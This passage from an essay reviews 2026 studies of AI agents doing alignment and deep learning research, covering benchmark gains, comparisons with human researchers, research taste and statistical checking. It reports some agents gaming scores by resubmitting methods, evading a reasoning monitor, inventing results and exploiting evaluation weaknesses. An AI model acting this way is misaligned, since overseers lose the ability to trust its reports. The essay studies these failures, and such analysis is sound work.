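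Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance it closed. For each failure, they combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes methods that neglect any one benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0. Combining benchmarks seems to have mattered, because optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere.

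The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on larger models. The largest increase in size was 4.7 times, for power seeking, and the increase for deception, the paper's opening example, was 4.5 times. In the power-seeking test, the larger model also came from a different developer, so the method's success didn't depend on a quirk of one model family. But the largest models in these transfer tests had only about 14 billion weights.

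### Agents against 28 researchers

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check on the model's general abilities.

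However, the people never saw how their ideas performed, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and learned from every result. On jailbreaks, the agents needed 14.5 hours to beat the best of seven human ideas, which nobody had been able to revise. Feedback may therefore explain much of the agents' advantage. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

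Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates the agents' performance. If 150 equally good methods had measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high on average. For deception, Anthropic's announcement further exaggerates the difference between agents and people by comparing the average of the agents' best methods from several runs (85%) with the average of all six human ideas (20%). The best human idea closed at least 51% of the gap.

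Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents different human ideas didn't help either. Different starting directions had helped a lot in the earlier study, but those directions were vague, and the human ideas were specific. The agents in the later study had also read a shared survey of published methods and may already have learned most of what they needed from it.

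### What the safety checks missed

The announcement overstates the evidence that the agents' methods worked "without degrading capabilities". The check rejected a method only if a model's score fell by more than roughly 11 to 13 points on a test of knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues show that instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten.

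In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best dataset, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Anthropic calls the small dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. But the agents optimised for this audit, which covers only ten failures, so a model trained this way could still behave much worse in other situations.

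A monitor that read the agents' reasoning found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods involved cheating. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the same monitor might miss cheating by an agent that tried harder to hide it.

They also warn that the benchmarks are only proxies for behaviour in real use, and that rare or new failures may have no benchmark. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and the 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers.

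### New ideas or better settings?

An agent can raise a score by finding a new idea or by tuning the settings of an old one. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine-learning tasks, in areas such as privacy, fairness and learning from little data. Every strategy used the model GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run. Each strategy ran three times on each task, for a total of 324 runs. The score is the improvement over a baseline divided by the full range of the measure, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10.

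| Strategy | How it decides what to try next | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Tree search in stages | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Keeps a change only if it raises the score | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that alternates improvements and repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist | Develops several ideas separately | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 0.132 |

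Simple hill-climbing almost matched the most complex strategy. Zou and colleagues suggest that hill-climbing works well when many small changes help and gets stuck when few do. Their own agent, which starts with hill-climbing and explores several branches once progress stops, scored 0.208. This result supports their explanation only weakly, because they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks that had suggested the explanation. The gain is also small compared with the variation between runs. On one task, for example, The AI Scientist-v2 scored an average of 0.349 ± 0.339.

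Zou and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried and its final score. Chen and colleagues similarly found that scores kept rising while the diversity of ideas stayed flat or declined slightly. But *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which diversity predicted performance on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. Zou and colleagues' correlation pools tasks with very different scores, around 0.9 on one and below 0.02 on another, so differences between tasks could hide a benefit of diversity within each task.

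Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, argues that agents do more than tune settings. Li analysed 10,469 experiments in which agents running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed networks to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days, they chose from 108,000 combinations of network components and training settings, along with continuous settings such as the learning rate. Li calculated how much of the variation in performance came from the architecture:

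η² = variation between architectures / total variation

In 838 runs completed after the last bug fix, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation (η² = 0.94). Li takes this as evidence of genuine architecture search. But in a balanced sample with ten runs per architecture, η² fell to 0.50. Most of the effect came from the choice of pretrained network that turns video frames into numbers. Among runs that used the best of these networks, the choice of the next component explained only 3.5% of the variation.

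More importantly, η² measures which choices matter for a task and is weak evidence of how an agent makes them. When Li tested 31 randomly chosen configurations on a second collision dataset, without any agent, architecture explained 75% of the variation.

Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and random search's was 0.965, where 1 is perfect. But Li started counting after the last bug fix, when the agents had already completed more than 7,000 experiments and found the best pretrained network. Random search started from nothing and had only 172 runs in total. So we can't tell from this comparison how much the agents' reasoning helped.

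One bug caused the system to score 8,730 experiments on a contaminated test set, and another made it silently ignore the agents' choice of loss function. The system's automatic repairs fixed 52 of 64 crashes on the first attempt, but people had to find the silent bugs. For much of the campaign, the agents drew conclusions from experiments that differed from the ones they had designed.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that agents start with varied ideas but, once something works, narrow to tuning settings and combining models. Claude Code repeatedly described a standard learning-rate schedule as a creative breakthrough. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 of agents' best solutions, judged only three (1.2%) to be novel, and found that 16 (6.3%) exploited weaknesses in the evaluation.

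Tuning hyperparameters is often a sensible way to raise a score. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026), explicitly telling an agent to do so improved its results in seven of nine competitions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) sorted agents' ideas into tuning and algorithmic changes, and for most models the most effective ideas were algorithmic. However, an algorithmic change can be a well-known technique that was missing from the agent's starting code.

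Agents' ideas also cluster when nobody is scoring experiments. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), agents proposed ideas based on published papers, and these ideas were substantially more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. The ideas also covered fewer of the topics that researchers worked on most the following year. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers.

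Chen and colleagues tried to counter this by accepting only methods that a language model rated novel enough. These methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In the audit, the new method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty can therefore lead to better methods, but people still have to test whether those methods work more widely.

### Scores and understanding

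In Wen and colleagues' study, one method reached a PGR of 0.68 by training the student first on the half of the data that the teacher had labelled most confidently, then on all of it at a lower learning rate. The rationale was that confident labels mark examples with structure the student can compress. But confident labels are probably also more accurate, so starting with them could help even if compression plays no role.

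To separate these explanations, a researcher with access to the correct labels could compare two starting sets with the same share of wrong labels, one built from confident examples and one from unconfident examples. If both worked equally well, the compression account would lose its main support. This experiment probably wouldn't raise the PGR, so an agent trying only to improve its score has little reason to run it.

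The agents ran many ablations, which are useful evidence but seldom explain why a part of a method helps or when it will stop helping. The failure on code was more informative. It suggests that the method needs a student whose initial predictions are fairly good, which a researcher could test by improving those predictions and trying again. Wen and colleagues had to set up the transfer test themselves, because the agents were working to raise the score on the chat data.

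The researchers say they can understand the agents' methods for now, and that understanding them takes far less time than inventing them. They also question whether agents need research taste if they try a diverse enough range of ideas. But they expect that optimising only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, at which point, they write, "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing".

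High scores are good evidence that agents can run experiments, learn from the results and improve a method cheaply. High scores are better evidence of understanding when each attempt tests a different explanation, as in Sakana's work on Doc-to-LoRA. Many questions in deep learning science, such as why grokking happens, have no score that measures progress.

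## Can agents judge which questions and results matter?

The most direct test so far suggests that agents are poor judges of which research ideas and results matter. In that test, agents did all the engineering for two open-ended projects, but they dropped promising ideas too early and produced papers that experts rejected. Two projects are a small sample. Some researchers think agents can make up for poor judgment by trying many different ideas. Others have begun training models to judge ideas, mostly by predicting citations.

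### Why importance is hard to measure

Suppose an agent logs 50 quantities during training, such as the loss and the overall size of the weights. These form 1,225 pairs, and if the agent also varies 20 settings, it can plot 24,500 relationships. Many will show a clear, repeatable pattern, but most of these patterns probably wouldn't help anyone understand anything else.

Power and colleagues could see grokking only because they kept training after validation loss got worse. Given the full curve, an agent that forecast every curve could have flagged this one as far from its forecast, because generalisation came so late. That delay was part of what made the result striking. However, bugs also produce surprising curves, and many real surprises don't lead to anything important.

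Other reasons to care about grokking appeared only later. Power and colleagues had noticed a circle inside the network, which became much more interesting once Nanda and colleagues worked out how such a network adds. Varma and colleagues' theory of competing circuits led them to ungrokking. A score calculated in 2022 could not have counted this later work.

The main argument for thinking that deep learning science will resist automation is that an agent can optimise only what it can measure now, while the value of a finding depends on what it later makes possible. But human researchers also have to guess which findings will matter, so the argument works only if agents guess worse than people, or if agents' guesses are harder to improve.

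### A parallel in mathematics

Mathematicians have the same problem even though a computer can check their proofs. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman, 2026) gives a deliberately silly way to produce true statements that aren't worth reading, which is to join every pair of true statements with "and", then do the same with the results. The number of statements roughly squares each time, so 10 statements become about 10^32 after five rounds.

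Barkeshli and colleagues look for the origin of importance in three places. A theorem may have a special position in the network of everything that is provable. It may have one only within the mathematics that people have developed so far. Or people may value it for social or practical reasons. For the first two, they suggest measuring a theorem's efficiency:

E(P) = m(P) / l(P)

Here l(P) is the length of the theorem's statement, and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. A theorem that takes 50 symbols to state and 10,000 to prove has an efficiency of 10,000 / 50 = 200, and anyone who quotes it avoids repeating the long proof.

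A scaling law is similarly valuable because it saves training runs. But efficiency doesn't show whether anyone needs the result. For example, the statement that some enormous number is prime can be short to write and very long to prove, though few other theorems may depend on it. Barkeshli and colleagues also point out that no program can calculate m(P) over all provable mathematics, only over a limited part of it. The measured importance of a theorem therefore depends on what people or machines have already explored.

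Their criteria therefore require an automated mathematician to do more than prove new theorems. It should select a few of its results as discoveries, explain why it chose them, and propose a research programme, which they say takes taste. They also want independent checks on its choices, including human evaluation. Deep learning science would need all of this too, but it has no network of proofs to measure. Researchers cite earlier findings, but a citation seldom shows whether the new work would have been impossible without them.

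### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no automatic score. It argues that scored tasks leave out much of research, such as deciding what evidence would settle a question, or recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

They also consider blind peer review too unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If a weak paper has a 15% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them has a 96% chance of getting at least one accepted.

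A shadow evaluation gives an agent the research question of an unpublished paper and asks the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online, and the graders have spent months on the question. Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The first question was whether researchers can describe and control a language model's personality through its weights. If someone fine-tunes a model on cheerful text and subtracts the old weights from the new ones, the difference is a direction in which the model becomes more cheerful. The agent had to develop a method for producing such changes, then test whether different traits are independent or can be combined and whether they affect a behaviour it had not trained directly.

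The second question concerned TabPFN and similar networks, which read labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of new rows. Their accuracy can fall without warning when the new data differ from the examples, and the right labels may arrive much later or never. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, but not when the data change in harmless ways. The alarm also had to use a property of these networks that ordinary ones lack.

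Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 with the open scaffold OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional money for GPUs, and web access. They could start helper agents and get reviews of their drafts from a separate agent and three outside AI tools. Kirgis and colleagues intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable papers.

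The authors of the original papers gave these grades:

| Criterion | Personality | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

An overall score of 2 means "reject" and a 1 means "strong reject". Before the experiments, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

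Most of them also expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, which didn't happen. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When one TabPFN result seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. In five cases, helper agents invented or misrepresented results, but the main agent caught it each time.

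### Where the agents' judgment failed

The agents began with reasonable hypotheses, which both sets of authors said resembled their own early ideas. But the agents had trouble deciding how much evidence they needed before giving up on an idea or settling on one.

In the personality project, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It got basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after about five hours. Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar haste in trial runs, so they had told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a separate agent judged the exploration sufficient, but this didn't solve the problem.

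In the TabPFN project, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. Its tests were too small and relied mainly on artificial changes to the data. A small test can easily miss a method that works. Suppose a method improves results by half a standard deviation, and the agent compares ten results with the method to ten without it. A standard significance test would detect the improvement only about 18% of the time. If the agent tested six such methods, it would have about a 30% chance of rejecting all of them. Detecting the improvement 80% of the time would take about 64 results in each group.

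The agent then wrote a paper arguing that the alarm it had been asked for couldn't exist. Its first main claim was that an alarm can't detect a change in the right answers if the inputs look the same as before. This is correct, but it follows directly from the task, because the alarm isn't given the right answers. Its second was that signals from inside the network offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example", since the agent had tried only a few signals. Nguyen agreed from experience that those signals don't work. The agent's measurements may therefore have been right, but they covered far too few signals to support a claim about internal signals in general.

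The agents also responded badly to criticism. In the personality project, the agent measured traits partly by counting words from a fixed list. A model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words, so the count could rise even if little else about the model had changed. David Africa, an author of the original personality paper, raised this problem, and the agent's AI reviewer had raised a similar one. Both also complained that the agent had picked the traits by hand.

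The AI reviewers never accepted the final drafts without reservation, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed new experiments or a new approach. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

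The AI reviewer rejected both papers, but this doesn't show that it had the judgment the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer might help train better agents, but they also note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether it can recognise good work would require giving it good papers too.

Both agents finished with less than half of their model credits spent, even though they still had obvious uses for the rest, such as testing the methods they had skipped or repeating their small experiments with more data.

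### What the authors did find interesting

The personality project produced one result that surprised Africa. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in many other situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The agent fine-tuned a model on the style of such answers without the harmful content, and the bad behaviour did not spread.

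This would be useful evidence about what causes the effect. But Africa also blamed the agent's small, hand-made datasets for its failure to produce emergent misalignment, which is difficult to produce even in good conditions. So the result could mean that style isn't enough, or that the training was too weak. The agent could have told these apart by adding harmful content to equally small datasets. If the bad behaviour had then spread, the finding about style would have been much stronger.

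The TabPFN agent's best result was an alarm that beat two published methods on artificial data. It scored 0.76 on that data but only 0.60 on real data, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Nguyen also thought the alarm largely copied earlier work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to see whether OpenClaw had caused the failures. This agent did better by finding and using a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. It also managed its budget differently, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Spending more therefore wasn't enough, because the agent also needed to decide which ideas deserved a larger test.

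### How much two projects can tell us

The graders co-wrote the evaluation, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the agents' work so others can check them. The specific faults, such as the circular word count, don't depend much on who found them.

A bug in OpenClaw made the TabPFN agent lose part of its working memory 14 times and the personality agent five times. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two papers were similarly poor even though one agent lost memory far more often. The bug could still have harmed both agents' work, but the rerun in Codex makes it unlikely that the bug was the main cause of the poor papers.

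A bigger gap is that nobody gave people the same questions and six days to work on them. The original researchers had months and far more GPU time, and many good researchers would also fail to write a NeurIPS paper in a week. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative paper. A human comparison would show how much of the failure came from the deadline, though the deadline probably doesn't explain why an agent stopped exploring after five hours of a planned 42.

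In Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two leaders of the project acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway progress in self-improving AI is imminent. They recruited collaborators with other views, who disagreed about why the agents failed. Some saw a lack of creativity, while others thought the agents had become locked into their first approach. The cause matters because, if the agents were locked in, starting fresh agents with a list of failed approaches might help a lot. The agents could have done this themselves but rarely did.

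The models are also no longer the newest. Opus 4.8 did noticeably better with extra reasoning, so stronger models may do better still. Kirgis and colleagues plan larger tests with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. Their current results are good evidence about two agents in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence about what agents will be able to do in a few years.

People had also chosen both questions in advance, so the evaluation tested whether agents can choose hypotheses, design tests and recognise a good result, but not whether they can find a question worth asking. Imbue's Catalyst likewise started with a phenomenon that people had picked. Noticing something like grokking and deciding to study it could be even harder.

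### Broader tests

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used more tasks but graded them automatically. They took five prize-winning or highlighted papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. The tasks included teaching a network new categories without erasing old ones and explaining predictions about data that change over time.

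An agent running on GPT-5 tried each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model credits per attempt. It beat the best older method in only one of 15 attempts and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours. In the one successful attempt, it also beat the human researchers' new method on one of the two main measures, 0.589 to 0.463, but scored below the older method on the other.

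The agent's ideas varied much less than their names did. In more than 20 attempts at the task about new categories, every method combined a small set of trainable weights with a penalty for changing important old ones. The instructions let the agent choose its approach and encouraged it to read the literature, but it usually stayed close to the methods in the supplied code.

However, ResearchGym suggests that poor judgment isn't the agent's only problem. Garikaparthi and colleagues reran the agent after telling it the main idea behind each missing method. On a materials science text task, its score rose to 83% of the human method's, from 49% for its best attempt without the hint. On a task about replaying past experience to train a game-playing or robot-control agent, it understood the idea, but its code never generated any data and it scored only 2%. The researchers conclude that carrying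 out ideas was a bigger obstacle than finding them.

This seems to conflict with the shadow evaluations, where the agents had little trouble with engineering. The difference is probably due partly to the newer model and the much larger budget. As agents get better at coding, poor judgment will cause a larger share of the remaining failures, even if judgment is improving too.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fits the same pattern. It turns 51 published papers into 461 tasks, each with a research question and incomplete code. Agents scored 20–35% on individual parts of the work, such as design or implementation, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time. Success on the whole task is much rarer because every part has to be right. For example, an agent with an independent 30% chance of success on each of four parts would succeed on all four only 0.8% of the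 time. But the benchmark compares agents' work with experiments that people had already designed, so its scores are little evidence of whether an agent would choose a better experiment.

### Can many trials replace taste?

Wen and colleagues, whose agents beat human researchers at training a strong model with a weak teacher, question whether agents need research taste. They argue that a sufficiently diverse set of attempts might do as well as taste, if taste only means choosing directions that turn out to work. They point out that an elegant idea can lose to a simple one. Their agents also succeeded with several ideas that the researchers had expected to fail and that a person with conventional taste might never have tried.

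Suppose an agent without taste has a 2% chance of picking an idea that works, and a good researcher has a 20% chance. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the researcher needs 14 attempts and the agent needs about 150. If each attempt costs $33, like the small grokking study described earlier, the researcher spends $462 and the agent spends about $5,000. The extra spending may be worthwhile, since the researcher's time is expensive. But at $10,000 an attempt, the agent would spend about $1.5 million.

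The calculation assumes somebody can recognise the success. Wen and colleagues could do this automatically with a score. For an open-ended question, the agent might have to rely on something like the automated reviewer from The AI Scientist. At the error rates given earlier, if 3 of the agent's 150 papers were good, the reviewer would accept two or three of them along with about 76 bad ones. Someone with good research judgement would then have to read nearly 80 papers, of which about 3% were good.

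The diversity in Wen and colleagues' study also came from people, who supplied the different starting directions and chose the problem and the score. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing good evaluations. That still requires taste, because someone has to decide which results would be worth having.

Many trials can therefore replace taste when each trial takes few resources and a reliable score shows which result is best. Some parts of deep learning science, such as searching for a formula that predicts new runs, meet both conditions. Choosing which phenomenon to explain also takes few resources per attempt, but it lacks a reliable score.

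### Can taste be trained?

Researchers have started to train models on records of what other researchers valued. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high long-term impact, which they measure by citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one was cited significantly more than the other. A model read both titles and abstracts, chose a paper, and received a reward if it had chosen the more cited one.

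Training raised a 30-billion-weight model's accuracy at choosing between two papers from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. An answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the order was reversed. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers published after the training period. It also improved at predicting review scores, and the gains held up when both papers came from the same researcher, so it had learned something more general than which researchers are famous.

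Predicting citations from an abstract is much easier than choosing an experiment. The abstract usually reveals what the researchers found, whereas researchers must use their taste to choose an experiment before anyone knows the result. Citation counts also favor fashionable topics, and unusual papers can take years to be cited, a delay that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

They then used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose follow-up ideas. Its ideas beat those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time and won 54.2% of comparisons with ideas from three leading models. But three language models decided the winners, and nobody carried out the ideas. Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also trained an idea generator on citations. They compared its proposals with real past ideas that had the same research goal, which makes the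 evaluation less circular. The proposals' estimated impact rose, but they did not test the ideas either.

In Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), *TIGER*, the aim is to learn one researcher's taste instead of a whole community's. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and three language models rated the same ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate judge on each set of ratings, then measured how often each judge predicted which of two ideas a researcher preferred:

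| Ratings used to train the judge | Agreement with researcher 1 | Agreement with researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each judge trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other researcher's preferences fairly well. The judges trained on language models' ratings did worse, and one predicted the second researcher's preferences no better than chance. Two people can't represent a whole field, but the result is a reason to be cautious about studies that use language models to decide whose ideas are best.

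Gu and colleagues also used the judges to train small idea generators. The two researchers preferred their own generator's ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model, in 36 of 60 comparisons. Choosing at random would give 36 or more about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

Small networks would allow a better test. A trained judge could first rank 50 proposed studies of how networks learn. Agents could then carry out all 50 for about $1,650, at $33 each, and researchers who hadn't seen the ranking could choose the results they would want to build on. If their choices matched the judge's ranking more closely than they matched an untrained model's, training would have improved the judge's ability to choose experiments. It would take longer to find out whether those results really mattered.

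## How can findings produced by agents be checked?

Agents can produce findings faster than people can check them, and more than half of those findings could easily be false. Repeating an experiment removes most chance errors. But an error in the code, data or assumptions can remain after any number of repeats, so somebody has to test the finding in a different way and understand what the agent did.

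### The arithmetic of many tests

Suppose agents test 1,000 hypotheses about neural networks, and 50 of them are true. If the tests have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, then on average they detect 40 of the 50 true hypotheses, and 47.5 of the 950 false ones pass by chance. About 54% of the findings are therefore false.

This can happen even if every agent does its job properly, because there are 19 false hypotheses for every true one. If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same tests would give 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so only 6% of the findings would be false. Agents with better research taste would therefore also produce more reliable findings.

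The simplest remedy is to replicate every positive result once and keep only those that pass again. At $33 a study, the first round costs $33,000 and the replications only about $2,900. The table shows what remains if all the false findings are due to chance, and what remains if a fifth of them come from a bug that the replications share.

| Stage | True findings | False, all from chance | Share false | False, a fifth from a shared bug | Share false |
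|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 40 | 47.5 | 54% | 47.5 | 54% |
| One replication | 32 | 2.4 | 7% | 11.4 | 26% |
| Two replications | 25.6 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 9.6 | 27% |

If the errors are independent, one replication works very well, although it also removes eight true findings. With the shared bug, a quarter of the findings that pass one replication are still false. A second replication doesn't help, because it removes more true findings while the 9.5 false ones from the bug pass every time.

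In deep learning, the easiest replication is a rerun with a new random seed, which changes little besides the starting weights and the order of the examples. Rerunning with new seeds would not have exposed the bug that made Li's system use a contaminated test set. Two agents may also use the same dataset and find a pattern that holds only there, or share a mistaken assumption, such as that a learning rate tuned on a narrow network also suits a wide one.

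Better statistics can't make up for errors in an agent's code. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) discusses methods that limit the share of findings that are false by adjusting the significance threshold for each new test as results come in. But it warns that an agent's code may accidentally train on validation data. The p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) are then too small, so no correction to the threshold will be reliable.

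Agreement between agents can mislead for the same reason. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. It points out that if all AI analysts settled on one method, their agreement could hide how much the result depends on that method.

### POPPER and e-values

A better check tests different consequences of a hypothesis. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe a system that does this. They call it POPPER, after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses. It works as follows:

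1. A design agent reads the hypothesis and a description of the available data, but not the data themselves. It proposes a measurable implication and a null hypothesis, which says that the effect is absent.
2. Another model checks that the test is relevant. If the main hypothesis is wrong, the null hypothesis of the test should be true.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
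4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into a running total.
5. If the total reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it reaches a maximum number.

An e-value is a number calculated from data that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like the payout from a $1 bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet makes no money on average, so a large payout is evidence that the null is false. The payout can reach $10 at most 10% of the time under a true null, because otherwise those cases alone would push the average above $1. Rejecting the null only when the e-value is at least 10 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 10%.

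Multiplying e-values is like starting with $1 and staking all the winnings on the next bet. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payout can't exceed $1, even if the agent chooses each bet after seeing the last result and stops whenever it likes. Ordinary p-values don't offer this protection, because an agent that kept running tests until one gave p < 0.05 would eventually get that result for almost any hypothesis.

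POPPER converts p-values to e-values with the formula e = κ × p^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. If κ is 0.5, this becomes e = 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. In an example from Huang and colleagues, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. One of the tests failed to run, and the published totals fit κ = 0.5 if that test is given an e-value of 0.5.

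| Test | p-value | e-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZAP70's protein binds to others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZAP70 is active in the same tissues as genes in the pathway | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that change ZAP70's activity also change the pathway's | none | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Rare ZAP70 variants go together with immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The first test found no support for the hypothesis and halved the total. The last test raised the total well above the threshold of 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

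Huang and colleagues tested POPPER at α = 10% on three sets of hypotheses. One set, DiscoveryBench, draws on published work in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering. The other two concern genes that may regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma.

| Measure | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER, false positives | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
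| POPPER, power | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Without the relevance check, false positives | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| With Fisher's method of combining p-values, false positives | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

Nine computational biologists who tested the interleukin-2 hypotheses had error rates and power similar to POPPER's but took almost ten times as long. POPPER needs a capable model, however. With Claude Haiku 3.5, it accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses.

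The false-positive rates would probably be higher in real research. To create false hypotheses, Huang and colleagues shuffled columns of the data, which removes misleading correlations as well as real effects. Their test therefore measures protection against chance correlations, but not against those produced by a hidden common cause.

Most findings can also be false even when the error rate for each hypothesis is controlled. With a 10% false positive rate and 60% power, the 1,000 hypotheses above would give 30 true findings and 95 false ones, so 76% of the findings would be false. A stricter α would lower that share but also reduce power.

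None of these tests involved deep learning. POPPER should be easier to use there in one respect, because an agent can train new networks for each test instead of reanalysing old data. But POPPER's null hypothesis is usually that two things are unrelated. Rejecting the hypothesis that weight decay has no effect on grokking would still leave several possible explanations of grokking, whereas a prediction like ungrokking tests one particular theory. If two theories each gave a probability for every possible result, the ratio of their probabilities for the observed result would be an e-value, but few explanations in deep learning are that precise.

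### Replicating published figures

Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent, Faraday, to replicate published results (*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, 2026). Faraday has 27 billion weights and directs Codex, which runs on the much larger GPT-5.5, to write code. Falck and colleagues work for Inherent, Faraday's developer, so the results below are the company's own.

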